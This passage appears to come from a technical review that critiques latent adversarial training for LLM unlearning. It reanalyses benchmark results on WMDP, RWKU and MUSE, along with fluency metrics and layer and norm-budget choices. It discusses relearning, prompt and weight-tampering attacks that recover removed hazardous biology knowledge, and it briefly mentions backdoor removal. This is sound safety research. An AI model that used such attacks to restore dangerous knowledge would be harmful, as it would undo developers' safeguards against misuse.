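The strongest argument for using LAT despite these drawbacks is that it might make forgetting harder to undo. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this with a very small relearning attack. They trained each unlearned model for 20 steps on a single batch of two examples from the forget set, and recorded the highest of its WMDP scores after 5, 10 and 20 steps. On average, the attack closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model's score for methods without LAT, and 59.9% for methods with it.

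The underlying scores suggest that LAT does not slow relearning. The models without LAT regained an average of 15.7 points, and the models with LAT regained 15.9. With RMU on cybersecurity, both versions regained 6.6 points. These percentages are lower for LAT because those models had forgotten more to begin with, so the same number of points is a smaller share of what they had lost.

LAT models scored about 5.5 points lower on WMDP before the relearning attack and 5.3 points lower after it, so the extra forgetting survived. However, none of the four differences after relearning reaches two standard errors. The attack used only two examples and 20 steps, far less than a determined attacker would use, and it had already reversed all of plain GA's forgetting in biology.

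Adding LAT to RMU lowered MMLU by 1.2 points and AGIEval by 2.1. It also lowered WMDP scores by 6.9 points in biology and 4.0 in cybersecurity. After relearning, those scores were 7.3 and 4.0 points lower than with RMU alone, although the 7.3 is especially uncertain. This could be a reasonable trade-off for a developer releasing the weights of a model with dangerous knowledge. It is less attractive for a model behind an API, where users can't freely fine-tune the weights.

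### Are the side effects minimal?

The paper describes the WMDP results as improved unlearning with "minimal side effects", and introduces the Harry Potter experiment as an improvement "without sacrificing the model's performance on other topics". The Harry Potter claim conflicts with a 1.7-point fall on MMLU. The paper acknowledges that MMLU is the one measure on which WHP-C-LAT does worse.

Adding the adversary to RMU lowered the MMLU score by a further 1.2 points, which is small relative to the original score of 0.599 but large relative to the 0.7 points lost with plain RMU. The total loss rose to 1.9 points, nearly three times the loss with plain RMU. The Harry Potter loss grew by a similar factor, from 1.1 to 2.8 points.

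The AGIEval results are more concerning. If guessing scores about 25%, the original Zephyr model scored only 14.5 points above chance. RMU removed 3.7 of those points and RMU-LAT removed 5.8, or 40%. LAT caused the smaller part of this loss, but the total is too large to call RMU-LAT's side effects minimal.

The paper's phrase is most accurate for GA, where the adversary reduced the damage overall. GA-LAT still scored 3.3 points below the original model on MMLU and 7.4 below on AGIEval.

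The pairs also can't show whether adding the adversary gives a better tradeoff between forgetting and general performance than unlearning harder without it. Sheshadri and colleagues say they care about the whole frontier between the two, but they report only one point on it for each method. Plain RMU with a higher learning rate or more steps might also reach 0.250 on WMDP biology, and it might lose more or less than 1.2 points of MMLU in doing so. The researchers could also tune an extra setting, the norm budget, in favour of the adversarial versions. A fairer test would train each version at several strengths and compare MMLU scores at equal levels of forgetting.

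Adversarial training can also lower general benchmark scores outside unlearning. When the same researchers added embedding and latent attacks to refusal training, MMLU fell from 0.639 to 0.613 on Llama-3-8B-instruct but barely changed on Llama-2-7B-chat, from 0.456 to 0.454. In their experiments on removing backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), LAT mostly lowered MMLU by 0.5 to 0.9 points. One model lost 2.3 points when training also used guesses at the trigger, although the paper reports a loss of less than one point.

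### Why the effect can go either way

In these experiments, adding LAT raised MMLU where the plain method had lowered it substantially. GA alone lost 11.9 points, and LAT recovered 8.6 of them. In a whitened, low-rank variant of the Harry Potter experiment, WHP-C alone lost 3.5 points, and LAT recovered 0.8. Where the plain method had lost about one point or less, LAT lowered the score further.

Part of this pattern would appear by chance, because an unluckily low score for the plain method makes both its damage and the adversary's benefit look larger. But chance cannot explain a gain of six standard errors. The explanation that follows is an interpretation, since Sheshadri and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

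One possible explanation is that the adversary directs GA towards the right tokens. Let z be the score (logit) that the model gives to the next token of the forget text before converting scores into probabilities. For the loss used here, the gradient with respect to that score is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\big[-\log(1-p)\big] = p$$

Training therefore pushes hardest on the tokens that the model already predicts confidently. In a virology paper, many of these are word endings, prepositions and stock phrases, and getting worse at predicting them makes the model worse at English. The adversary raises the probability of the whole text, including technical terms that the model would otherwise predict poorly. Those terms then contribute a larger share of the gradient, so more of the training goes into removing the knowledge itself.

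The perturbation may also help by moving the forget-set activations away from those of ordinary text. Plain GA and the retain loss push the model in opposite directions at nearly the same activations, since a paper on viruses and a Wikipedia article share most of their grammar. If the forget loss is applied at displaced activations, the two losses conflict less.

RMU has less to gain from either effect. Its forget loss treats every token alike regardless of probability, and its second term already keeps retain-set activations close to their original values. RMU had lost only 0.7 points on MMLU, so there was almost nothing to recover. The adversary also makes the model scramble a wider region of activations, which can still include those of harmless text.

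If this account is right, the adversary's effect on GA should shrink when the forget loss applies only to technical terms, and also when the retain set is closer to the forget set. Neither experiment would need much compute on a 7B model.

### Newer and larger models

Llama-2 and Zephyr-7B date from 2023, and all the models Sheshadri and colleagues used had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Current models are many times larger and contain far more knowledge, so the losses measured here may be larger or smaller in them, or may even become gains.

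A later test by Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, complicates the results for RMU. They compared eight unlearning methods, including RMU with and without LAT, on Llama-3-8B-instruct, a model from 2024. Three of the researchers also worked on the earlier paper. The table gives the results they published on LLM GAT's *Model Tampering Evals* page. MT-Bench grades a model's replies in conversation, and its scores are rescaled here so that 1 is the top score.

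| Measure | Original | RMU | RMU + LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| AGIEval | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| MT-Bench | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| WMDP biology | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| WMDP biology, strongest prompt attack | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| WMDP biology, strongest tampering attack | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

LAT again lowered the AGIEval score, this time by 3 points, but slightly raised the MMLU and MT-Bench scores. Surprisingly, the model with LAT retained more hazardous biology knowledge than the one with plain RMU, both before any attack and after attacks on its prompts, activations or weights. On Zephyr, LAT had increased forgetting at some loss of general ability. Part of this model's advantage on MMLU and MT-Bench may come from its weaker unlearning.

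Each result comes from a single model and has no standard error. For each method, Che and colleagues saved eight checkpoints during training and reported the one with the best balance of forgetting and general ability, so the two RMU models may come from different stages of training. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the gains on Zephyr as a general property of LAT.

The same results show that MMLU can fail to detect a large loss of ability. The model unlearned with GradDiff kept 0.52 on MMLU but fell to 0.13 on MT-Bench, where the lowest possible score is 0.1. It could still answer many multiple-choice questions correctly, but LLM GAT describes it as struggling with basic fluency. GA-LAT's recovery on MMLU would be more convincing alongside a test of its writing.

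The closest paired test on a 2025 model comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which tested circuit breaking with and without LAT. Circuit breaking trains a model to divert its internal activations when it processes harmful text. The LAT version attacked six layers, with four steps per update. The two versions performed about equally well overall, and the one with LAT tended to resist some prompt-based attacks better. This suggests that LAT need not do much harm to general ability on a newer model, but an overall comparison could miss a loss of one or two MMLU points, the size of the effect on Zephyr.

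Larger models may also respond differently to the plain methods. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied RMU and GA to Zephyr-7B and to Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model with more than four times as many parameters. The two methods' scores differed by up to 26 points on the paper's matched WMDP tests for Zephyr, but by less than one point on every measure for Qwen3-32B. If GA is at least as precise as RMU on a model of that size, the damage that LAT repaired on Zephyr may not occur.

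## Paired experiments on nearby knowledge and fluency

A model can keep its MMLU score and still lose many facts close to the forgotten topic, which researchers call over-forgetting. In Yuan and colleagues' example, a model trained to forget J.K. Rowling should no longer be able to name the author of Harry Potter, but should still be able to name Harry's best friends. In eleven of their twelve paired comparisons on RWKU, the inner adversary lowered the neighbour-set score.

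### How a model loses neighbouring facts

To create RWKU's neighbour questions, Jin and colleagues collected the subjects that each famous person's Wikipedia page links to, filtered them by popularity and with GPT-4's help, and generated questions about them that do not involve the person. One neighbour of the businessman Mark Cuban is the company Broadcast.com. Llama-3-8B-Instruct originally correctly gave the company's former name as AudioNet, but after unlearning Cuban, it answered "NetChannel" with GA and "Netcom" with NPO. Some neighbouring facts survive unlearning. For example, after unlearning Marlon Brando with either method, the model could still name the director of *The Godfather*.

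One cause of over-forgetting is that forget texts contain neighbouring facts. Stephen King's Wikipedia page mentions films based on his books, and RWKU's neighbour questions for King are about those same films. Jin and colleagues ran GA on Wikipedia passages and also on biographies that the model had written itself. Both versions lowered the forget score by about 38 points, but the neighbour score fell by 22.6 points with the Wikipedia passages and by only 11.7 with the model's own texts. The researchers suggest that the Wikipedia passages include more irrelevant knowledge. (The Wikipedia version also trained for four epochs, or passes through the data, instead of three.)

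An inner adversary could add to this damage if the activations for neighbouring facts lie within its norm budget of the forget-set activations.

### Exchange rates on RWKU

Yuan and colleagues unlearned ten RWKU targets one at a time from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and averaged the results. Each model generated its own forget texts, and the retain set consisted of similar texts about unrelated people. Training lasted one epoch. The adversary perturbed layer 4 and took six attack steps before each update. The researchers tested GA and NPO with three retain options (no retain loss, cross-entropy and KL divergence), which gives six pairs for each model.

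The trade-off is easier to compare as an exchange rate:

$$\text{exchange rate}=\frac{\text{points lost on the neighbour set}}{\text{points removed from the forget set}}$$

Llama-3 originally scored 76.9 on the forget set and 87.6 on the neighbour set. NPO lowered these scores to 40.3 and 75.1, a loss of 0.34 neighbour points for each forget point removed. Adding the adversary lowered them to 15.5 and 63.3, and this further drop took away 0.48 neighbour points for each forget point removed.

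The table gives the same calculation for all twelve pairs. Llama-3.1 originally scored 66.2 on the forget set and 72.0 on the neighbour set. "CE" stands for the cross-entropy retain loss.

| Model and method | Forget score, plain → adversarial | Neighbour score, plain → adversarial | Rate of plain method | Rate of adding the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, GA | 68.4 → 57.2 | 79.8 → 74.0 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
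| Llama-3, GA + CE | 68.8 → 62.6 | 81.4 → 79.7 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3, GA + KL | 66.1 → 54.0 | 75.5 → 69.9 | 1.12 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3, NPO | 40.3 → 15.5 | 75.1 → 63.3 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3, NPO + CE | 46.3 → 21.4 | 76.5 → 70.5 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3, NPO + KL | 45.4 → 19.5 | 77.6 → 69.4 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1, GA | 52.4 → 30.2 | 41.4 → 24.3 | 2.22 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1, GA + CE | 56.3 → 42.0 | 56.9 → 57.6 | 1.53 | −0.05 |
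| Llama-3.1, GA + KL | 59.7 → 49.2 | 64.6 → 59.8 | 1.14 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1, NPO | 38.3 → 18.7 | 66.7 → 58.6 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1, NPO + CE | 40.5 → 20.2 | 70.3 → 61.1 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1, NPO + KL | 41.4 → 20.7 | 71.6 → 63.0 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

A model so damaged that it answered nothing correctly would have an exchange rate of 1.14 (87.6/76.9) on Llama-3 and 1.09 on Llama-3.1. Plain GA's rate on Llama-3.1 was 2.22, about twice as bad, because GA removed more neighbouring knowledge than target knowledge.

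With GA, the adversary's rate is lower than the plain method's in all six pairs. This resembles the MMLU results on Zephyr, where adding an adversary also helped GA and hurt RMU. The final model can still be poor even when the added step has a better rate. Measured from start to finish, AdvGA without a retain loss has a rate of 1.33 on Llama-3.1, which is worse than total collapse.

NPO is a better test because the plain method works reasonably well. On Llama-3.1, the adversary's rate is higher than plain NPO's in all three pairs. With a retain loss, plain NPO removed about 25 forget points and lost less than two neighbour points. Adding the adversary removed about 20 more forget points but lost about nine more neighbour points. This pattern does not hold on Llama-3, where the rate rises in one pair, falls in another and stays the same in the third.

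These rates are imprecise. RWKU has about 57 neighbour questions per target, or roughly 570 for ten targets, and Yuan and colleagues report no standard errors. A difference of one or two points, such as the small neighbour gain for GA with cross-entropy on Llama-3.1, could easily be noise. The rates for plain GA on Llama-3 are especially uncertain because the forget score fell by only 8 to 11 points. If both falls for GA without a retain loss were off by two points each, in opposite directions, the rate could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 1.5.

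Jin and colleagues kept questions that Llama-3-8B could already answer, which helps explain why that model starts 15.6 points above Llama-3.1 on the neighbour set. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that Llama-3.1 contains less knowledge of these subjects.

All the runs removed one person at a time. Jin and colleagues found that forgetting many people together was much harder, and that plain GA began to collapse at 30 targets. The rates in the table may therefore not hold for a long list of deletion requests.

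### Longer training without an adversary

An exchange rate, like Sheshadri and colleagues' pairs, cannot show whether longer plain training would have reached the same forget score with a smaller loss. The forget points credited to the adversary come after those the plain method removes, and later points may be harder to remove with any method. A rise from 0.34 to 0.48 could therefore be due to the amount of forgetting rather than the adversary.

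Jin and colleagues' original RWKU experiments give some idea of what longer training does. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three epochs with plain GA and plain NPO, and averaged the results over 100 targets. The comparison is rough because Yuan and colleagues used ten targets, and the two groups may have used different learning rates. The table shows the change from each group's model before unlearning.

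| Method on Llama-3, no retain loss | Epochs | Forget points removed | Neighbour points lost | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA, Yuan and colleagues | 1 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 0.92 |
| AdvGA, Yuan and colleagues | 1 | 19.7 | 13.6 | 0.69 |
| GA, Jin and colleagues | 3 | 37.7 | 11.7 | 0.31 |
| NPO, Yuan and colleagues | 1 | 36.6 | 12.5 | 0.34 |
| AdvNPO, Yuan and colleagues | 1 | 61.4 | 24.3 | 0.40 |
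| NPO, Jin and colleagues | 3 | 53.4 | 18.1 | 0.34 |

The longer run of plain GA removed almost twice as much target knowledge as AdvGA and lost less neighbouring knowledge. The apparent benefit of adding an adversary to GA may therefore come from comparing AdvGA with a poor plain baseline.

The plain and adversarial versions of NPO are closer. Plain NPO lost 0.34 neighbour points per point of forgetting, both at 36.6 points of forgetting and at 53.4. At the same rate, it would have lost about 21 neighbour points by AdvNPO's 61.4 points of forgetting, compared with AdvNPO's 24.3. This is an extrapolation, and the last few points might be harder to remove.

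The longer plain runs probably take less computation too. Without a retain batch, a plain GA step takes the computation of three forward passes, and six attack steps at layer 4 add the equivalent of 10.5 more. One epoch of AdvGA therefore takes about 4.5 times as much computation as one epoch of GA. For NPO the ratio is about 3.6, because the reference model adds a forward pass to both versions. Three plain epochs take three times as much as one, assuming the forget texts are the same size.

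However, the adversary is meant to make the knowledge harder to recover, and the exchange rate only partly measures this because the forget score includes RWKU's hand-designed attacks but not optimised suffixes. When Yuan and colleagues attacked their models with such suffixes, forget scores rose by nearly twice as much for the plain models as for the models with LAU. They didn't include a plain model with equal forgetting or equal computation, so the test doesn't show how much of this resistance longer plain training would provide.

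### Claims about side effects

Yuan and colleagues write in their abstract that their methods improve forgetting by over 53.5%, reduce neighbouring knowledge by less than 11.6%, and have "almost no impact" on general capabilities. These percentages compare each adversarial method with its plain version.

Five of the twelve neighbour losses are larger than 11.6%, so that figure isn't an upper limit. The largest is 41.3%, for AdvGA without a retain loss on Llama-3.1. The twelve changes average a loss of 11.3%, which matches a figure in the paper's list of contributions. The 53.5% for forgetting seems to come from a different set of results. Forgetting improves by an average of 37.7% across all twelve pairs, but by 53.9% across the six NPO pairs. Those six have an average neighbour loss of 11.9%, slightly above the stated 11.6% limit. The 2025 AAAI conference version has the same table and still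 gives both 11.6% and 11.3%.

Comparing against the plain method also leaves out the damage that method had already done. On Llama-3, AdvNPO's neighbour score is 15.7% lower than NPO's but 28% lower than the original model's. On Llama-3.1, AdvGA keeps only a third of the original model's neighbour score.

The claim about general ability holds for most of the pairs. Factuality, measured with trivia questions, changes by between −3.5 and +1.1 points in eleven of the twelve. In the twelfth, AdvGA on Llama-3.1, it falls from 48.7 to 28.8; the original model scored 61.2. Truthfulness falls in nine pairs, but the average change over all twelve is only 1.1 points. Reasoning shows no consistent change. Yuan and colleagues omit MMLU, although RWKU includes it, so their results can't show whether LAU causes the one- or two-point MMLU losses that Sheshadri and colleagues found with RMU and the Harry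 Potter method.

RWKU also measures the model's prediction loss on passages unrelated to the target. In the same table, the adversarial versions of Llama-3.1 have a loss 48% to 73% lower than the plain versions. This is hard to explain, because a lower loss normally means better prediction, and forgetting one celebrity shouldn't make a model so much better at predicting unrelated text. On Llama-3, the adversary raises this loss by 34% for NPO with KL divergence and 48% for GA with KL divergence. Yuan and colleagues don't discuss these changes, which may come from how they calculated the score or may be a side effect that the utility tests don't detect.

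### Measuring fluency

RWKU measures fluency by giving the model general instructions and calculating how varied the word sequences in its replies are. For sequences of n words, the entropy is

$$H_n=-\sum_g p(g)\log_2 p(g)$$

where g is a particular sequence and p(g) is its share of all the n-word sequences in the text. The fluency score is a weighted average of the entropies for pairs and triples.

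A text of 129 words contains 128 pairs of consecutive words. If every pair is different, the entropy of the pairs is 7 bits, the maximum for this length. If the text alternates between two words, it has only two different pairs and an entropy of 1 bit. Ordinary prose falls in between because it repeats pairs such as "of the". Words picked at random from a dictionary would almost never repeat a pair, so they would score higher than good prose. The measure can detect a model repeating itself, but the score can also rise as the text becomes nonsensical.

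Entropy also depends on the length of the text. "I do not know the answer" has five word pairs, so its pair entropy is about 2.3 bits, though it is fluent. This may be why Jin and colleagues' fluency score fell from 705.8 to 588.1 when they trained Llama-3 to refuse questions about a target.

In Yuan and colleagues' results, Llama-3.1 after AdvGA has the highest fluency score, 730.1 compared with 695.2 for the original model, even though it lost two-thirds of its neighbour score and more than half of its factuality. When Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3 to prefer false descriptions of a target, fluency also rose, from 705.8 to 725.9, while factuality fell from 53.5 to 25.8. False statements can be well written, so this second result doesn't prove that the prose got worse, but it does show that a high fluency score doesn't mean a model is undamaged.

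The adversary raised the entropy score in all six GA pairs and lowered it in all six NPO pairs. The largest fall was from 695.9 to 663.1, for NPO without a retain loss on Llama-3. This may be because AdvGA makes replies more disordered while AdvNPO makes them shorter or more repetitive, but checking that would require reading the replies.

Other researchers treat this kind of score with caution. *A Single Example Can Improve Zero-Shot Data Generation* (2021) uses entropy to measure diversity and counts spelling and grammar mistakes to measure fluency. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), ungrammatical word lists and repeating loops match or beat trained language models on the entropy of single words. Among recent unlearning papers, *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) calls RWKU's measure a "fluency proxy", and *Learning What to Forget* (2026) uses RWKU's original scores mainly for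 tuning and for comparison with earlier work. Its main results rely on judge-based scores.

An alternative is a gibberish classifier, a separate model trained to recognise nonsensical text. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) includes one in its tests because unlearned models often give random or meaningless replies to questions about the forget set. Unlike entropy, the classifier should give a low score to a string of unrelated words.

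The classifier can also miss failures. *AGTAO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on TOFU, plain GA took the fluency score of Llama-2-7B-chat from 0.87 to 0.00, correctly indicating that the model had collapsed. On MUSE's news articles, however, the model after GA still scored 0.61, against 0.76 for the original, even though its score on questions about the retain set had fallen to zero. Text can look like normal language without answering the question, so entropy and the classifier are most useful alongside a test of correct answers and cannot replace one.

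### News articles in MUSE

Yuan and colleagues also tested LAU on MUSE's news articles with a Llama-2-7B model. They trained for ten epochs and chose the checkpoint with the best balance between forgetting and utility. The original model scored 63.9 on questions about the forget set and 55.2 on questions about the retain set.

| Method | Forget-set knowledge, plain → adversarial | Retain-set knowledge, plain → adversarial | Relative change in retained knowledge |
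|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 53.8 → 41.7 | 44.4 → 39.6 | −10.8% |
| GA + CE | 61.4 → 49.0 | 50.4 → 38.8 | −23.0% |
| GA + KL | 62.9 → 58.8 | 50.9 → 52.2 | +2.6% |
| NPO | 9.4 → 6.1 | 11.0 → 7.3 | −33.6% |
| NPO + CE | 52.1 → 45.6 | 40.2 → 39.7 | −1.2% |
| NPO + KL | 54.8 → 43.1 | 48.9 → 43.4 | −11.2% |

Adding the adversary changed retained knowledge by anywhere from a 2.6% gain to a 33.6% loss. The 33.6% figure is misleading because it represents only 3.7 points, since plain NPO had already lowered retained knowledge from 55.2 to 11.0. GA with cross-entropy lost the most in absolute terms, at 11.6 points. Among the pairs that lost retained knowledge, NPO with cross-entropy had the best trade-off, because adding the adversary removed 6.5 points of forget-set knowledge and only 0.5 points of retained knowledge.

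Some of the plain baselines are weak here as well. GA, which is supposed to stop the model from reproducing the forgotten articles, raised the score for verbatim reproduction from 58.4 to 73.5. AdvGA lowered it to 22.8, which is 69% below plain GA and 61% below the original model. Because GA made reproduction worse, the 69% figure overstates how much the adversary adds to a working unlearning method.

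Four of the six pairs also use a retain loss, which makes their retain-set scores weaker evidence about neighbouring facts than the RWKU results.

The adversary also removed almost all of plain NPO's privacy benefit, which was to help hide the fact that the model had ever trained on a text. On PrivLeak, where the ideal score is zero, the original model scored −99.8. Plain NPO improved this to −25.4, but AdvNPO, which adds the adversary, scored −95.5.

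## Parameter sweeps: layer, norm budget and attack steps

Yuan and colleagues' main results on neighbouring knowledge come from one configuration of the adversary, a perturbation at layer 4 with six attack steps. A different configuration might have done less damage. A parameter sweep can test this by training the model several times and changing one setting each time. Yuan and colleagues swept the layer and the number of attack steps, and the AGTAO paper reports the same two sweeps for another method with a latent adversary. Neither paper reports a sweep of the norm budget.

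### The perturbation layer

A perturbation at one layer changes the input to every layer above it, so a small perturbation near the bottom of the network can grow as it passes through later layers. Near the top, few layers remain to amplify it, but the adversary's task is also easier. The last layer's output feeds almost directly into the next-token scores, so a perturbation there can raise the forgotten answer's score without making the model recall anything.

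Yuan and colleagues varied the perturbed layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0 (the embeddings) to 30 and recorded forget and neighbour scores for one unlearning target. Shallow layers worked best, except for the embeddings, where the attack was entirely ineffective. As the attack moved deeper, the scores approached those of the same method without an adversary.

Yuan and colleagues think shallow perturbations work better because they affect the output more and are therefore easier to optimise. This is plausible, but their explanation of the embedding results is weaker. They argue that a latent perturbation should imitate an adversarial suffix, whereas perturbing the embeddings alters the whole prompt. In a Llama model, however, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so adding a suffix doesn't change the activations of the question before it at any layer. A perturbation that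 covers the question is therefore no more like a suffix at layer 4 than at layer 0.

Embedding attacks also seem to work in refusal training. Sheshadri and colleagues tested Llama-2 with prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the harmful answer. These attacks succeeded 27.7% of the time against the original model, 7.3% after R2D2 and 4.3% after refusal training with embedding attacks. Refusal training itself accounts for some of the drop, and refusing is a different task from forgetting. Still, the result makes it unlikely that embedding attacks are useless in general.

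In the AGTAO paper, Li and colleagues found that layer 10 worked best for Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU. They agree with Yuan and colleagues that attacks at the very bottom and near the top work badly, but disagree about the layers in between. They call layer 10 the "semantic entry", where the network moves from syntax to meaning. In their account, perturbations at layers 0–2 affect only features of individual words, while layers 20–30 are too close to the output for backpropagation to update the weights effectively.

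The explanation for the deep layers is incomplete. The forget loss depends on the sum of the activation and the perturbation, so its gradient still reaches the weights below the attack. But with a deep attack, fewer layers process the perturbed activations, so fewer can learn to resist them.

Li and colleagues also compared the perturbation with vectors for ten names from the forget set and ten from the retain set. Its cosine similarity was above 0.6 with the forget-set names and close to zero with the retain-set names. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016, so 0.6 is far above chance. However, a perturbation that makes a forgotten answer likely might resemble the names in that answer at any layer. To support the idea of a semantic entry, the researchers would need to show that the similarity changes around layer 10.

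They attack layer 4 of 26 in gemma-2-2b-it, which is 15% of the way up the network, whereas layer 10 of Llama-2's 32 layers is 31% of the way up. If both choices are good, the best relative depth is not fixed. The two groups also used different models, benchmarks, forget losses and norms, any of which could explain the different choice of layer.

Sheshadri and colleagues usually attack four layers, each with its own norm budget. They report that attacking several layers typically worked better than attacking one, but give no scores for the alternatives. Four budgets also allow more total perturbation than one, so a fair comparison would keep the perturbation that accumulates by the last layer the same size. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) derives an approximation for how perturbations at several layers accumulate in this way.

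RMU leaves fewer layers to choose from, because a perturbation above the RMU layer cannot affect the forget loss. Sheshadri and colleagues got their best results from attacking the activations just before the RMU layer. Attacking the RMU layer's own output would only move the target, because minimising

$$\|h+\delta-cu\|_2^2$$

pushes h towards cu − δ instead of cu. An attack one layer lower passes through a trained layer first, and an attack two layers lower passes through two. The extra layer may amplify the perturbation, which would explain why the lower attack needed a smaller budget before the model could unlearn at all. This experiment is about distance from the RMU layer, so it does not show that shallow attacks are better in general.

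Without an adversary, the last layers can be the best place to intervene. *Less is More* (2026) constrained the activations at different layers of Llama-3.2-1B during unlearning. It measured extraction strength, which is higher when a model can reproduce forgotten text from a shorter opening. Extraction strength was 0.498 when the method constrained the first layer, 0.487 for a middle layer and 0.182 for the last. Constraining the last five layers lowered it to 0.165, but model utility was 0.568, compared with 0.588 for the first layer. A layer that works well for attacks during training may not work well for the unlearning itself.

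### What a norm budget means

A number such as 0.1 doesn't describe a norm budget unless the paper also names the norm. Yuan and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, its L2 norm. AGTAO limits the largest change to any one coordinate, the L∞ norm. In d dimensions, the two norms satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

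The activations of a 7B or 8B Llama model have 4,096 dimensions, so an L∞ limit of 0.1 per coordinate allows a Euclidean length of up to 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4. An L2 budget of 6.4 allows the same length but also lets the adversary change a single coordinate by 6.4, which is 64 times the L∞ limit. AGTAO's adversary probably uses much of the available length, because it follows only the sign of the gradient and so moves every coordinate by the same amount at each step.

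The number of tokens also matters if an L2 budget covers the whole text. In a text of 512 tokens, if the adversary spreads the perturbation evenly, the norm of each token's perturbation is about 4% of the budget. If the budget applies to each token separately, each token gets all of it. The formulas in the two papers that use L2 budgets allow either reading.

The effect of a perturbation also depends on the length of the activation it changes. Huu-Tien and colleagues measured forget-set activations in Zephyr-7B, averaged over the tokens in each text. At layers 3–10, the averages were shorter than 6.5, the usual length of RMU's target vector. At layers 11–31, they were longer. A perturbation of length 6.4 could therefore cancel almost any of these averages at layer 10 or below, but would be smaller than the activation at later layers. (Averaging shortens the vector when tokens point in different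 directions, so the activations of individual tokens may be longer.)

The same researchers tested how sensitive each layer is to noise. They added a fixed noise vector ξ to the mean forget-set activation h and calculated the relative change in the output of the layers g that follow:

$$\Phi=\frac{\|g(h+\xi)-g(h)\|^2}{\|g(h)\|^2}$$

This sensitivity fell with depth in Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Huu-Tien and colleagues conclude that later layers need more noise to make the output equally random. Longer activations in later layers could produce much of this pattern on their own. If g passed its input on unchanged, Φ would equal ‖ξ‖²/‖h‖², so doubling the activation's length would reduce the sensitivity to a quarter.

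This suggests another explanation for the results of Yuan and colleagues' layer sweep. They write the budget as a constant and don't mention adjusting it for each layer. If they used the same budget throughout, then relative to the activations, the attack was probably largest at the embeddings and smallest near the output. An attack that was too large in early layers and too small in late ones would produce the pattern they found, even if depth had no effect of its own.

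### Adjusting for activation length

Huu-Tien and colleagues tested a similar idea in unlearning without an adversary. Ordinary RMU pushes activations towards a target of the same length at every layer. Their Adaptive RMU sets the target's length to β times that of the original activation. They tried β values of 2, 3, 5 and 10 and report results for 5.

On Zephyr-7B, this lowered average biology accuracy by a further 15.6% at layers 11–31, where ordinary RMU had been ineffective. A large enough push can therefore work at late layers, and latent attacks there might also work better with a larger norm budget. But accuracy also fell by a further 13.1% at layers 3–10, so part of the improvement came from pushing harder at all layers.

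Huu-Tien and colleagues also publish scores for every layer from 3 to 31. The table shows some of these for Adaptive RMU. Each cell gives accuracy on WMDP biology, which should be low, followed by accuracy on MMLU, which should stay high.

| Layer | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8 / 60.0 | 71.2 / 62.0 | 67.3 / 58.7 |
| 4 | 49.9 / 57.7 | 45.3 / 60.2 | 28.9 / 57.2 |
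| 7 | 26.1 / 56.5 | 29.3 / 60.0 | 26.3 / 55.7 |
| 8 | 63.3 / 59.9 | 33.7 / 60.1 | 24.5 / 47.3 |
| 10 | 27.1 / 53.7 | 65.1 / 61.8 | 26.1 / 47.4 |
| 11 | 27.4 / 48.1 | 64.9 / 61.3 | 27.6 / 35.1 |
| 12 | 27.1 / 49.3 | 62.8 / 61.5 | 31.4 / 54.5 |
| 17 | 30.3 / 45.4 | 35.5 / 61.3 | 27.4 / 56.7 |
| 31 | 64.8 / 60.1 | 70.4 / 62.1 | 66.0 / 58.2 |

Adjacent layers can give very different results. On Yi-6B, unlearning worked at layer 7 but almost completely failed at layer 8. On Mistral-7B, moving from layer 11 to layer 12 raised MMLU accuracy by 19.4 points and biology accuracy by only 3.8. Layer 10 worked well for unlearning biology from Yi-6B but badly for Llama-3-8B. If results with a latent adversary vary this much, a sweep on one model is a poor guide to the best layer for another.

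Huu-Tien and colleagues used Adaptive RMU to remove economics, law or physics from Zephyr-7B while trying to keep the rest of MMLU. Accuracy on all three subjects fell to 30% or below at only eight of the 29 layers. At each of those eight, accuracy on the remaining MMLU subjects also fell, from 58.9% to 45.2% or lower.

### The missing budget sweep

Sheshadri and colleagues swept the norm budget in every experiment, but their paper gives neither the budgets they chose nor the scores for those they rejected. Yuan and colleagues and the AGTAO paper do not report their budgets either. The norm budget is therefore the least documented of the three settings, although it determines how far from the forget set the forget loss applies. Sheshadri and colleagues and Li and colleagues link to their code, which might contain the chosen values but would not replace a sweep that reports forget and neighbour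 scores.

Huu-Tien and colleagues' sweep of RMU's target length c gives a rough idea of what a larger norm budget might do. Increasing c lowered WMDP accuracy further but also significantly lowered MMLU accuracy. The two settings may have different effects, because c sets the length of the target that RMU moves activations towards, while a norm budget limits a perturbation that the model learns to resist.

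Sheshadri and colleagues published one experiment on the shape of the budget. An L2 budget allows the same movement in every direction, but real activations vary far more in some directions than others. The researchers therefore compared activations for Harry Potter text and its generic rewrite, found the main directions of variation, and rescaled the space so that each had equal variance. A limit in this whitened space permits larger movements in directions where the activations vary more.

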